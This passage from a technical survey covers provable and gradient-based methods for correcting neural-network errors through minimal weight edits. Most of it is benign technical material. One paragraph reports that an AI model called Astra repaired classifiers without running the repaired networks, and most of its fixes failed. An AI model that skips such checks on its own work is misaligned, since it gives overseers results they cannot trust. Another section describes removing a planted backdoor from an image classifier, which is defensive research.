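Unlike an ordinary ReLU network, the repaired network is not continuous. The activation copy still switches neuron B on at x = 1, but B's edited value there is 1.13 instead of 0, so the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. The maintainer also cannot copy the new weights back into an ordinary network, because B's larger weight would switch it on at about x = 0.47. The output at 0.5 would then be about −0.73, outside the required range.

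The edit is therefore minimal only for one layer of the decoupled network, and it may be smaller or larger than the smallest edit for the same layer of the ordinary network. In the hand-sized network with a gap of 0.1, the decoupled method lowers one weight of the second neuron by 0.5125, less than a third of the 1.76 that the ordinary network needs. The smaller edit is enough because that neuron stays on even when its sum is negative, so it passes on −0.05 instead of zero. The decoupled method needs the larger edit when a neuron is only just off and has a large outgoing weight, because a tiny edit could switch that neuron on in the ordinary network but not in the decoupled one.

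### Repairing whole regions of inputs

Because the activation patterns are fixed, the method can also correct infinitely many inputs at once. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces, one for each activation pattern, and within each piece the output is a linear function of the input. Editing the value copy changes these linear functions but does not move the boundaries between pieces. If the output meets a set of linear constraints at every corner of a piece, it meets them throughout the piece. The method therefore finds every piece that overlaps the required region and imposes the constraints at the corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points.

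In the one-input example, suppose the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the linear program includes 1 twice because the edited network may have a different value on each side. Lowering A's weight by 0.2 is enough to meet the bounds. This edit doesn't move either neuron's switching point, so it causes no jump and would work in the ordinary network too.

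Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to an ACAS Xu network with seven layers and 13,350 weights. They could list the pieces efficiently only in one- or two-dimensional regions, so they repaired ten flat slices through the five-dimensional input space. The safety property accepts either of two advisories. A linear program can't express that choice, so at each key point they required whichever of the two already scored higher. The repair took 21.2 seconds, including 7.0 seconds in the linear programming solver. The repaired network corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the slices and stayed correct on another 5,466 inputs that the original had handled correctly.

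They contrast this run with the one that Goldberger and colleagues stopped after several days, but the older run was meant to prove the property across the full five-dimensional region, while the newer method guaranteed it only on ten slices. The 21.2-second run also edited only the last layer, since the method proved that no other single layer could satisfy the constraints. No ReLU follows the last layer, so this repair would work equally well in an ordinary network. The run is good evidence for the key points but provides little evidence about hidden-layer edits.

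Sotoudeh and Thakur tested repairs to a handwritten-digit network on 100 pairs of images, each with a clean digit and a foggy version of it. They required the right answer for every mixture of the two, which produced 16,024 key points. Repairing the output layer took 18.4 seconds, while repairing the hidden layer before it took 655.7 seconds, nearly all of it in the solver.

The method also worked on SqueezeNet, a much larger image classifier. With 752 images to correct, it found a repair in seven of the ten layers tried, proved that no repair existed in two others, and ran out of time on one. The repair with the lowest drawdown took about eight and a half minutes, but trying all ten layers in sequence took just over four hours.

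### Keeping the ordinary network

A decoupled network needs special software and takes longer to run. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) reports that one took 0.35 seconds to process 10,000 digit images, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original network. The paper's tool, APRNN, changes only the weights and biases of an ordinary network. Like the decoupled approach, it keeps the activation pattern fixed, but it uses extra constraints instead of a second copy of the weights.

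The maintainer chooses one layer whose weights may change. The biases in that layer and all later layers may change too, since biases are only added to the sums and don't multiply one another. APRNN then runs a reference input, usually the one to correct, through the original network and records which neurons are on. The linear program requires those neurons to keep sums of at least zero and all others to keep negative sums. While these conditions hold, the output is linear in the edit, so the correction is one more linear constraint.

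In the paper's first example, a network outputs 0.25 at x = −1.5 and −0.25 at x = −0.5, but both outputs should be between −0.1 and 0.1. Only one hidden neuron is active for these inputs. Its value is −x, and the network's output is half that value minus 0.5. APRNN changes the neuron's input weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2. The outputs become 0.1 and −0.1, and the neuron stays active for both inputs.

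Every edit that satisfies the pattern constraints works in the ordinary network, but the constraints exclude some edits that would also work. In the hand-sized network, the original pattern has the first neuron off and the second on. No change to the four hidden weights can give the correct class a positive lead within that pattern, so the linear program has no solution, even though an edit of size 1.76 would work.

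Allowing the output biases to change solves this. Lowering one hidden weight by 0.5 makes the logits equal, and bias changes totalling 0.1 create the needed gap between them, so the edit has an L1 size of 0.6. However, the bias changes shift that gap by 0.1 on every input.

The maintainer can also take the pattern from a different reference input. In one example, Tao and colleagues require an output of at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3, and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three inputs lie in the same linear piece, and no straight line meets all three conditions. The decoupled method fails because it cannot move the boundaries between pieces. APRNN succeeds when it takes the pattern for x = 2.5 from x = 1.5, which lies in another piece.

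An APRNN edit is therefore the smallest among those that produce the chosen pattern. Its size combines the changes to the weights with the changes to the outputs on the inputs being repaired. Tao and colleagues treat both as proxies for drawdown.

To correct a region of inputs, APRNN first edits the earlier layers until all the region's corners share one activation pattern. The conditions for a pattern are linear, so the same pattern then holds everywhere between the corners, and the network is linear across the region. APRNN then corrects the corners in a later layer. Without the first step, correcting the corners can leave errors between them. In one example, a repaired network gives 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3, both within the limit of 0.4, but about 0.53 at x = 2. The edit can spread over several layers. Each step is a separate linear program, and the total change isn't guaranteed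 to be the smallest possible.

This let Tao and colleagues repair an ACAS Xu network across its full five-dimensional input space. They divided the areas covered by five safety properties into 27,600 small regions and repaired them all in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably satisfies all five properties without separate verification. In a smaller test, they took 56 seconds to repair 24 boxes that contained violations. The edit corrected all 169,625 violations tested outside the boxes but introduced violations at 0.60% of roughly 284 million points that had been safe.

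APRNN also worked on image classifiers much larger than SqueezeNet. Tao and colleagues corrected 50 misclassified images at a time in ResNet152, which has 60.2 million weights, and VGG19, which has 143.7 million. The repairs took between 32 and 61 minutes, and drawdown ranged from 0.02 to 1.33 percentage points. They edited a layer near the end of each network, which keeps the linear program small. Their implementation of the decoupled method ran out of memory on the same tasks.

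On three digit networks, APRNN had lower drawdown and better generalisation than the decoupled method. The methods edited different layers in two of the three cases, which may account for some of the difference. In the third, where both started from the same layer, APRNN had a drawdown of 2.72 points and raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 19 points, while the decoupled method had a drawdown of 9.55 points and raised accuracy by 9. APRNN took 92 seconds and the decoupled method took 11.

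This method works less well with smooth activation functions. Hardswish, for example, is linear only below −3 and above 3, so the constraints force every affected sum out of the range between them. Correcting 100 foggy digits this way lowered accuracy on clean digits by 25 points with Hardswish and by 42 points with GELU, an activation function common in language models. Correcting a single image lowered it by less than half a point with either function, so the problem is much less serious when there is only one error to fix.

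### Bounding the output over a region

APRNN's running time depends on the number of corners, which doubles with each additional input that can vary. When 16 pixels of a digit image could vary, there were 65,536 corners and the repair took 13,193 seconds. If all 784 pixels could vary, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presented a method called PREPARED. It calculates upper and lower bounds on every neuron's output over the whole region, instead of using corners, and requires the bounds on the final outputs to satisfy the property. This is difficult because the bounds depend on weights that the solver hasn't chosen yet.

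Suppose an input x can be anywhere from 1 to 3, and its weight w is unknown. The largest possible value of wx is 3w if w is positive and w if w is negative. PREPARED adds a variable v with two constraints, v ≥ w and v ≥ 3w. The smallest v that satisfies both is the upper bound, whatever the sign of w. Minimising the L1 norm uses the same method to turn an absolute value into two linear constraints. The upper bound on a ReLU's output works the same way, since it must be at least zero and at least the upper bound on the neuron's sum. For the ReLU's lower bound, PREPARED uses a straight line that never lies above the true value.

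PREPARED lets weights change only in the first edited layer, and biases change in that layer and all later ones. If the next layer's weights could also change, the calculation would multiply one unknown by another. With this restriction, the problem is again a linear program, and solving it gives the smallest edit for which the calculated bounds prove the property. These bounds can be loose because they allow combinations of neuron outputs that no real input produces, so the method may reject a smaller edit that would have worked.

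Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and properties from the 2022 edition of an annual verification competition. It succeeded in all 423 cases where a network violated a single property, taking at most 45 seconds for each. Two alternatives, which edited a network repeatedly until verification software confirmed that it satisfied the property, succeeded in 185 and 117 of those cases within ten minutes per case. When a network had to satisfy all its properties together, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so these results don't show whether the edited networks were still useful.

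Other tests did measure accuracy. The edited models had to give the right answer on each chosen input and on every slightly altered version of it. In the image tests, each colour value could move by at most half a step (CIFAR-10) or one step (TinyImageNet) on a scale of 0 to 255. The language model was a 12-layer version of BERT that classifies sentences as positive or negative.

| Model | Inputs in the edit | Time | Accuracy before and after |
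|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image classifier, 17.2 million weights | 50 foggy images | 88 s | 79.24%, 75.25% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier, 51.9 million weights | 50 foggy images | 663 s | 28.85%, 28.16% |
| BERT, smaller alterations | 66 sentences | 981 s | 84.07%, 83.52% |
| BERT, larger alterations | 26 sentences | 326 s | 84.07%, 82.42% |

PREPARED secured every input in all four tests. APRNN, which can handle only a sample of points from such regions, secured 5 of the 50 CIFAR-10 images and 12 of the 50 TinyImageNet images. The BERT result is less impressive than it looks, because 60 of the 66 sentences met the requirement before the edit. The four-point loss on CIFAR-10 is also large for an edit to fix 50 images, although the edit corrected most versions of those images with lighter or heavier fog.

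### Constraints on gradients, and larger language models

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) includes the largest models in this line of work. Its method, ProGrad, constrains the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights instead. Researchers often use input gradients to estimate which words or pixels most influenced an answer.

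ProGrad uses the same pattern constraints as APRNN. When the pattern is fixed and only one layer's weights can change, the input gradient is linear in those weights. In the hand-sized network with only the second neuron on, for example, the correct class's lead changes by −2(2 + w₂) per unit of the first input and −2(−1 + w₄) per unit of the second. A linear program can therefore find the smallest edit that limits these rates, though, as with APRNN, it is the smallest only among edits that keep the chosen pattern.

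Tao and Thakur tested ProGrad on two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They chose sentences whose sentiment the small model misclassified but a larger model from the same family got right. For each sentence, they calculated how much each word contributed to the larger model's answer, and required the small model's contributions to match within a set tolerance. ProGrad met every constraint. Editing Llama took 9 minutes for 100 sentences and 10 for 200, while editing Qwen took 28 and 32 minutes. On a separate set of sentences, Llama's accuracy was 60.55% before editing and changed by at most one point, while Qwen's rose by about two points from 85.89%.

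They also edited ResNet152 so that its explanations for corrupted images matched those for the clean originals. Editing with 100 images took 22 minutes and lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, while editing with 1,000 took 3 hours 51 minutes and lowered it by 0.88 points.

These times are short for models of this size because ProGrad can leave the early layers unchanged, so the size of the linear program depends only on the layers it edits. The tests also constrain only the explanation, not the answer, which makes the task easier than it might seem. In the paper's one illustrated Llama example, the edit also corrected the answer, but nothing in the linear program required it to. To guarantee the answer, a maintainer would have to add a constraint on it, which is possible in principle because the output is also linear in the edit while the pattern holds.

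## Estimating the edit from gradients and deciding which layers to change

The solvers in the previous section have handled models of up to 1.7 billion weights, partly by editing only a few layers. For larger models, or before choosing which layer to edit, a maintainer can estimate the edit from gradients, which standard training software computes for models of any size. An edit estimated this way is not guaranteed to be the smallest, or even to work.

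### The first-order edit

Let g be the gradient of the logit gap between the correct class and its top rival, taken with respect to the weights that may change. A small edit δ changes the gap by about g·δ, so the correction becomes one linear condition, g·δ ≥ d, where d is the deficit. This is the output-layer condition with gradients in place of activations, and it has the same kind of solutions:

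$$\text{L2: } \delta=\frac{d\,g}{\|g\|_2^2}\qquad\quad \text{L1: } \delta_k=\frac{d}{g_k}\ \text{ for the weight } k \text{ with the largest } |g_k|$$

The L2 edit changes every weight in proportion to its gradient and has size d/‖g‖₂. The L1 edit changes a single weight and has size d/|g_k|. Computing either edit takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as one training step on one example.

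Optimisation researchers know the L2 formula as a way to set step sizes in training. The method in *Stochastic Polyak Stepsize with a Moving Target* (2021) approximates one example's loss by a linear function of the weights, then moves to the nearest weights where that function is zero. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) gives the original Polyak step the same geometric interpretation, as a projection onto a flat surface. The first-order edit uses the same projection, with the deficit in place of the loss.

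The gradient also predicts how the edit affects other inputs. If g′ is the gradient of the gap between the same two classes on another input, the L2 edit shifts that gap by about d(g·g′)/‖g‖². The edit therefore interferes with inputs whose gap depends on the same weights.

### Why the step needs repeating and checking

The first-order step is exact when only one layer changes and no neuron switches on or off, because the output is then linear in the edit, as in the previous section. It is inexact if a neuron switches, or if several layers change, because their changes multiply one another. A third class can also end up scoring higher than both classes in the calculation.

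In the hand-sized network, the estimate is badly wrong because a neuron switches off. With a safety gap of 0.1, the deficit is 4.1. The gradients for the second hidden neuron's two weights are −6 and −8, and those for the first neuron are zero because it is off. The L1 step therefore lowers the weight with gradient −8 by 4.1/8 = 0.5125. This switches the second neuron off too, so both logits and every gradient in the network become 0, and the gradients can't guide a second step. The edit of about 1.76 that would work has to switch the first neuron on, but that neuron's gradients are zero both before and after the first step.

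The decoupled method arrives at the same 0.5125, which works there only because no neuron can switch.

Large models have many active neurons, so a step rarely silences all of them. More often it closes too little of the gap, or too much. The maintainer then has to recompute the gap and the gradient at the edited weights and step again. Adding the steps together can correct the answer, but the total usually isn't minimal, because the early steps followed gradients that no longer apply. It is better to measure the whole edit from the original weights each time:

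$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\frac{d_{\text{now}}+g_{\text{now}}\cdot\delta_{\text{now}}}{\|g_{\text{now}}\|_2^2}\;g_{\text{now}}$$

Here δ_now is the current edit and d_now is the deficit that remains after it. If the process converges, the edit points along the gradient at the edited weights, as any smallest L2 edit must where the gap is smooth. The edit may still be only a local minimum, in which case a smaller one exists elsewhere.

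*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes how an AI model called Astra tried to repair image classifiers damaged by further training on mislabeled photographs. Astra calculated a single correction directly from the weights, rather than taking a gradient step, and judged its size from weight statistics. The correction was usually too small. In one set of 43 attempts, Astra never ran the repaired network. 31 of these attempts failed, including 22 that removed only part of the damage. Running the network once would have revealed the problem.

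### The smallest change in one layer for a chosen output

Evans and Tanner solve a related problem exactly. They fix the desired value of every logit, then find the smallest L2 change to one layer that produces those values:

1. Choose the target logits.
2. Work backwards through the later layers to find the sums that the edited layer would have to compute. Let Δs be the difference between those sums and the current ones.
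3. Find the smallest weight change that shifts the layer's sums by Δs.

For one input, with z the activations entering the layer, the answer is

$$\Delta W=\frac{\Delta s\; z^{\top}}{\|z\|_2^2},\qquad \text{with size}\quad \frac{\|\Delta s\|_2}{\|z\|_2}.$$

For several inputs, z and Δs become matrices Z and ΔS with one column per input, and the solution is ΔW = ΔS Z†, where Z† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of Z. Multiplying by Z† works like dividing by Z, and it gives the smallest solution when there are many. When no exact solution exists, for example because two inputs produce identical activations but need different sums, the formula gives the closest fit.

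The set of inputs can include some whose outputs should stay the same. Their columns in ΔS are zero, so the rank of the edit is at most the number of outputs that change, however many others it preserves. Correcting one output therefore needs only a rank-one edit, in which every neuron's weights change by a multiple of the same list of numbers.

Preserving the answer on another input can require only a slightly larger edit. In the five-layer toy network from the earlier sections, the smallest L2 edit to the output layer has size 1.55, and it reduces the margin of a second input by 4.38. The two inputs' activations are (10, 1) and (1, 10). An edit that leaves the second input's logits unchanged can use only the part of (10, 1) that is perpendicular to (1, 10). That part has length 9.85, compared with 10.05 for the whole, so the edit grows only to 1.59. The edit must be much larger when the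 activations are similar, because little of the first is then perpendicular to the second. With many protected inputs, there may be no part of the first activation that is perpendicular to all the others.

Step 2 requires the later layers to be locally invertible, so that suitable sums exist near the current ones. An ordinary ReLU can violate this because it turns every negative sum into zero. The theorem still applies if the relevant sums stay positive throughout, because the ReLU then leaves them unchanged. In a network that narrows towards the output, many different sums can give the same logits. The formula gives the smallest edit for the sums the user picks, but other sums may allow a smaller edit.

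The size of the edit also depends on the target logits. In their test, Evans and Tanner flip a correct answer by moving the top two logits towards each other by equal amounts until they just cross, while keeping the other logits fixed. With two classes, this equal split gives the smallest edit in the output layer, but in a hidden layer it can require a larger edit than necessary. Suppose one neuron feeds only the correct class, through a weight of 10, and another feeds only the rival, through a weight of 1. Closing a gap of 2 with an equal split means raising the first neuron's sum by 0.1 and lowering the second's by 1, a change of size about 1.005. Raising the first sum by 0.2 closes the same gap. The published minimum is therefore exact for its target, but it may be larger than the smallest edit that flips the answer.

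The test used a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. Its activation function was a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them and so is invertible. For one input, the smallest edits were:

| Layer changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 edit for the chosen output | 0.421 | 0.198 | 0.151 | 0.104 | 0.105 |

Fixing the error in the fourth or fifth layer took about a quarter of the weight change needed in the first. This pattern doesn't hold for every network. When the same researchers used penalised training on a ten-layer linear network, the required change grew from the second layer onwards and fell again only at the last.

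### Estimates for a language model

Language models don't satisfy the invertibility condition exactly, so for them Evans and Tanner replace the backward calculation with the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian, the table of gradients of every output. This is again a first-order estimate, but for a whole target output instead of a single gap.

They applied it to Phi-2, a small language model from 2023 with 32 blocks of layers. Later layers, such as layer 30, needed smaller changes to alter the output than earlier ones did. They used these sizes to estimate how far one could compress Phi-2's weight matrices before its answers changed, and got a rank of about 1,900, down from the full 2,560, on the samples they examined.

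Evans and Tanner's lower bound, which does not require invertibility and covers changes to any number of layers, gave a more conservative rank of about 2,100. For a repair, the bound implies that the edit's L2 size is at least d/(√2 L), where L is the Lipschitz constant. For a large network, they estimate L as the largest singular value of the Jacobian at the current weights, which is the most the Jacobian can stretch a unit change. With this L, the bound never exceeds the first-order estimate d/‖g‖₂, so the two values give a local range for the smallest edit. The true minimum can lie outside this range if a neuron switches along the way, and Evans and Tanner describe the linear estimate as a tool for analysing sensitivity, not a certificate.

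### Changing several layers together

A joint edit can leave any layer alone, so the smallest edit across several layers is never larger than the smallest edit to one of them. If two layers are equally sensitive, editing both instead of one reduces the first-order estimate of the edit's size by about 29% under L2 and by half under L-infinity. Under L1 the estimate stays the same, because it puts the whole change on one weight.

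Refaeli and Katz built a tool that looks for smaller edits by changing more than one layer. It splits the network in two at a chosen layer and proposes new activations there. A solver then finds the smallest edit that makes the first half produce those activations, and the smallest edit that makes the second half turn them into the right answer. The tool keeps the smallest combined edit it has found when time runs out.

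The choice of proposals strongly affects both the size of the weight change and the accuracy afterwards. On 100 single errors in the digit network, random proposals gave a mean L-infinity change of 0.152 and a mean accuracy of 0.687 after the edit. A greedy search, which moves one activation at a time by 0.5 and keeps the best move, gave a mean change of 0.0133 and a mean accuracy of 0.943. A more elaborate tree search did no better than the greedy search.

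In the main comparison, the greedy two-layer search barely improved on editing the final layer alone:

| | Mean change, two layers | Mean change, final layer | Mean accuracy, two layers | Mean accuracy, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error (2,000 cases) | 0.0305 | 0.0307 | 0.9397 | 0.9394 |
| Two errors (2,000 cases) | 0.0459 | 0.0464 | 0.9178 | 0.9163 |

The lowest accuracies were also similar. For one error, they were 0.5856 with two layers and 0.585 with one. The published table swaps the lowest and highest accuracy for the two-layer edits. The final-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer and had a limit of 1,000 seconds.

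The true benefit of editing a second layer under L-infinity is probably larger than the measured saving of about 1%. The greedy search starts from the final-layer edit and improves on it only if changing some activation by 0.5 helps, so it probably missed many smaller edits. The single three-layer run also seems to have missed smaller edits. After an hour it had found an edit of size 0.251, larger than any of the 2,000 final-layer edits for one error. The experiment therefore shows that joint edits are hard to find, but it doesn't establish how much they could save.

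### When the smaller edit does more damage

The toy network of Refaeli and Katz gives another reason to doubt whether a smaller joint edit is worth having. Its activations imply two separate paths to the last hidden layer. The first has a weight of 0.01 followed by one of 1,000 and ends in an activation of 10. The second has a weight of 100 followed by one of 0.01 and ends in an activation of 1.

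The gradient of the gap with respect to the first path's 0.01 is −2,000. The L1 estimate for this weight is therefore a change of 22.1/2,000, or about 0.011, which is 200 times smaller than the estimate for the output layer. But no change to the hidden layers alone can correct the answer. The activations can't go below zero, and the correct class has the lower output weight on both neurons, so at best the two classes tie. To correct the answer, an edit must make the correct class's output weight higher than the other class's on at least one neuron. Since these weights start 2 apart, every successful edit must have an L1 size above 2.

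The published two-layer edit, of size 2.11, sets the early weight of 0.01 to zero, which switches off the stronger neuron, and adds 2.1 to an output weight. Refaeli and Katz note that this edit may not be the smallest, and at least two smaller ones exist. The first raises the same early weight by 0.03, which lifts the activation from 10 to 40, so changing an output weight by 2.0525 is enough, for a total of about 2.08. The second sets the other path's weight of 0.01 to zero, which removes the weaker neuron's contribution, and changes an output weight by 2.01, for a total of 2.02.

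Suppose again that another input produces activations of 1 and 10 in the last hidden layer, and that its correct class is the first. (This requires a version of the network that takes more than one number as input.) The margin for this input is 22 before any edit.

| Edit | L1 size | Second input's margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One output weight | 2.21 | 19.79 |
| Early weight to zero, plus one output weight | 2.11 | −1 |
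| Early weight raised by 0.03, plus one output weight | 2.08 | 19.79 |
| Other path's 0.01 to zero, plus one output weight | 2.02 | −0.01 |

Refaeli and Katz call the edit of 2.11 preferable to the one of 2.21 because it affects the network's behaviour less, but on this second input it changes the behaviour more. Both edits that set a 0.01 to zero break an answer that was safe by a wide margin, because this tiny weight change removes a feature from every input. The edit of 2.08 is smaller than the output-layer edit but gives exactly the same answers. It makes the feature four times stronger and makes the network rely on it a quarter as much, so the reduction in size comes entirely from how the network happens to scale its numbers. Under a norm that counts all weights equally, a change of 0.01 is negligible even where later weights multiply it by 1,000.

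### Choosing which weights to edit

Gradients show where a small change would have a large effect on the error, but not where it would do the least harm, so several methods use other evidence to choose which layer or weights to change.

The simplest way to choose a layer is trial and error on a set of practice edits. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of three language models. Using a single fixed layer worked nearly as well as picking the best layer for each fact. With Llama 2, on one standard dataset, the efficacy score was 0.967 for the fixed layer and 0.969 for the best layer per fact. The largest gaps were on a dataset of biographies, at about six and eight points for two of the models. Even there, the fixed layer beat the one chosen by causal tracing, by 0.826 to 0.689 with GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing is a method for finding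 the layers that carry a fact while the model recalls it, and these need not be the best layers to edit. Datta and colleagues also estimate the best layer from gradients averaged over many practice edits, which avoids relying on one error's gradient. But they chose the fixed layer by efficacy, so it isn't necessarily the layer with the fewest side effects.

Other methods select individual neurons. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) rank layers and then neurons by approximate Shapley values. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, measures how much a team member contributes to the result, averaged over all the ways the team could form. An evolutionary search then adjusts the weights of the top-ranked neurons, with a small penalty on the squared L2 norm of the change.

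The ranking made a large difference. In an image classifier with a planted backdoor, editing the top-ranked neurons cut the backdoor's success rate by 99.1% and accuracy by 0.6%. Editing the same number of random neurons cut the success rate by only 0.5%, and editing the lowest-ranked ones by 0.05%. Results were best with 20 neurons, since using fewer left out some that mattered and using more made the search harder. Across three backdoored classifiers, finding and repairing the neurons took 80 seconds on average. But these repairs target whole families of failures and use many examples. In the backdoor case, the ranking also compares the faulty model with a clean version of it, which someone correcting an ordinary error doesn't have.

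In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024), Yang, Huang and colleagues correct single errors in vision transformers, which are image classifiers that use the same kind of layers as language models. They first fine-tuned different groups of three consecutive layers on 100 images of volleyballs that the model had misclassified as basketballs. Fine-tuning the feed-forward parts of layers 8 to 10, out of 12, gave the best balance between generalisation and locality.

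Within those layers, a second network selects which weights to change for each error. Yang and colleagues made training errors by pasting a patch from one photograph onto another, which changes the model's prediction. They trained the second network to pick a small set of weights such that five steps of gradient descent on them would restore the original prediction. To fix a real error, the maintainer runs this second network once and fine-tunes only the weights it picks.

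The test set contained 2,354 photographs and 1,952 AI-generated images that the model got wrong. Nearly every method corrected almost every error, so they differed mainly in side effects and generalisation. Yang and colleagues measured locality on 2,071 images chosen because their predictions were easy to disturb, with the model's top two probabilities less than 0.05 apart. Their selector gave the best trade-off between locality and generalisation of the methods compared, with edits that changed between 0.83% and 12.4% of the model's weights. Changing fewer weights improved locality but reduced generalisation.

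A control experiment suggests that the selector helps mainly with very small edits. Randomly chosen weights did about as well as fine-tuning with an L1 penalty, and were clearly worse than the selector only when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the weights. In a model of this size, 1.65% is still more than a million weights, so gradient descent can find a correction in almost any random subset. Twenty random neurons give it far less to adjust, which may be why random choice failed so completely in the backdoor test. Training the selector took about nine hours on one graphics processor, which is reasonable for a maintainer who expects to make corrections regularly but hard to justify for a single wrong answer.

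## Fine-tuning on the error, with and without a penalty on weight change

Fine-tuning is the easiest correction to make. The maintainer resumes gradient descent on the misclassified input, using the same software that trained the model, and stops once the answer is right. This procedure does not explicitly limit the size of the edit, but it comes close to producing a small one in the output layer.

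### One error in the output layer

Classifiers usually train on a loss called cross-entropy. The model turns its logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, p_c. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the output weights by

$$\Delta\delta_c=\eta\,(1-p_c)\,z,\qquad \Delta\delta_j=-\eta\,p_j\,z\ \text{ for every other class } j,$$

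where z is again the list of activations entering the layer. Each class's weights change by a multiple of z, as they do in the smallest L2 edit. With two classes the two multiples are also equal and opposite, so fine-tuning moves along the straight line that leads to the smallest L2 edit. Its only possible fault is to go too far.

In the toy network of Refaeli and Katz, the activations are 10 and 1 and the correct class trails by 22. At a learning rate of 0.01, each fine-tuning step reduces this gap by at most 2 × 0.01 × 101 = 2.02. After 11 steps the correct class still trails by 0.10, and the twelfth step puts it ahead by 0.96. The total edit has an L2 norm of 1.62, compared with 1.55 for the smallest edit that gives a lead of 0.1. Shrinking the total edit by 3.7% would give the smallest one.

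The overshoot depends on the learning rate and the stopping rule. At a rate of 0.1, two steps are enough to correct the error, but the second raises the lead to 15.5 and the size of the edit to 2.64, 70% more than necessary. Cross-entropy also never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the lead until it is stopped. A maintainer who trains until the correct class has a probability of 99% ends with a lead of 4.6 and an edit of size at least 1.87.

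With more classes, cross-entropy lowers each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability, which can work well. In the earlier example with a correct logit of 0 and rivals at 10 and 9, small steps lower the leading rival faster until the two rivals are nearly level. If training stops when the correct logit leads by 1, the logits are almost exactly 7, 6 and 6, as in the minimal L2 edit.

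Fine-tuning works less well when many wrong classes share the probability. This is common in language models, whose classes are tens of thousands of word pieces called tokens. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 1%, its top rival has 20%, and thousands of others share the rest. The first fine-tuning step raises the correct logit about five times as much as it lowers the rival's, whereas the minimal edit raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The step therefore needs about 20% more L2 change than the minimal edit to close the gap by the same amount. It also lowers the logits of thousands of tokens that weren't preventing the right answer.

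### Fine-tuning every layer

If all layers can change, gradient descent no longer follows a straight line and can fail to correct the error, as it does in the toy network. One of the network's early weights is 0.01, and the gradient of the gap with respect to it is −2,000. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers that weight by 20 and lowers another weight of 0.01, on the other path, by 2. Both weights are now negative, so both neurons in the last hidden layer switch off, the logits tie at zero, and no gradient remains. The edit has an L2 size of about 20, roughly 13 times the smallest output-layer edit, and the answer is still not right. A lower learning rate gives a smaller edit but ends in the same tie, because the two small weights reach zero long before the output weights change noticeably.

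*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) proves conditions under which gradient descent ends near its starting point, for squared error rather than cross-entropy. In a linear model, gradient descent converges to the solution closest to the start in L2 distance. In a nonlinear model, its distance from the start is at most 4β/α times the distance to the closest solution, where α and β are the smallest and largest singular values of the Jacobian near the starting weights. For a single gap, the Jacobian is one gradient, so β/α is the ratio of its greatest length to its smallest. The proof also requires that this gradient change little across the region. In the toy network, the gradient's length falls from about 2,000 to about 200 when the first neuron switches off, then to zero, so the theorem does not limit how far gradient descent moves the weights.

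Real networks rarely fail this completely, but the results depend heavily on the choice of layers and optimiser. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then made 1,000 separate edits, each training the classifier to give one test image a random label and stopping as soon as it did. Plain gradient descent on the whole network changed the test error by 3.8 points on average. RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight, changed it by 2.29 points on the whole network, 1.77 when only the third of four groups of layers could change, and 22.8 when only the first could. With Adam, a popular optimiser, the change was at least 19.4 points for every group.

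RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. On the first step, this moves every weight by the same amount, which is the L-infinity pattern, and these edits took only about three steps. RProp uses only the sign of each gradient, so it follows that pattern at every step. It changed the test error by 1.99 points. L-infinity edits did the most damage on average in the output-layer examples, but here both optimisers did less damage than plain gradient descent, so the ranking of norms in an output layer may not carry over to a deep network.

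### Adding a penalty on the size of the edit

The obvious way to stop fine-tuning from going too far is to charge for weight change:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The minimal edit is required to correct the error. Fine-tuning with a penalty instead trades off the correction against the size of the edit, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is too small, the edit is larger than necessary, and if λ is too large, the optimum leaves the answer wrong.

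The limit on λ is easy to work out when two classes compete and the gap changes linearly with the edit. Let m be the gap to close and s the size of the smallest L2 edit that closes it. When the classes tie, the loss falls by m/(2s) per unit of edit size, while the penalty rises by 2λs. The edit passes the tie only if the first number is larger:

$$\lambda<\frac{m}{4s^2}.$$

For the output layer of the toy network, the limit on λ is about 2.3. With λ set to 2, the correct class leads by 0.24 and the edit has size 1.56, very close to the minimum. With λ set to 3, the correct class is still behind by 0.56.

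Evans and Tanner ran such a sweep on the five-layer network whose exact minimal edits they had calculated. They trained one layer at a time for 3,000 epochs (passes over the data) to flip a correct answer. We calculated the last column of the table with the formula above, using an original margin of about 5.6, which we inferred from their weakest edits.

| Layer | Smallest edit | Edit at λ = 1 | Edit at λ = 100 | Edit at λ = 200 | Estimated limit on λ |
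|---|---|---|---|---|---|
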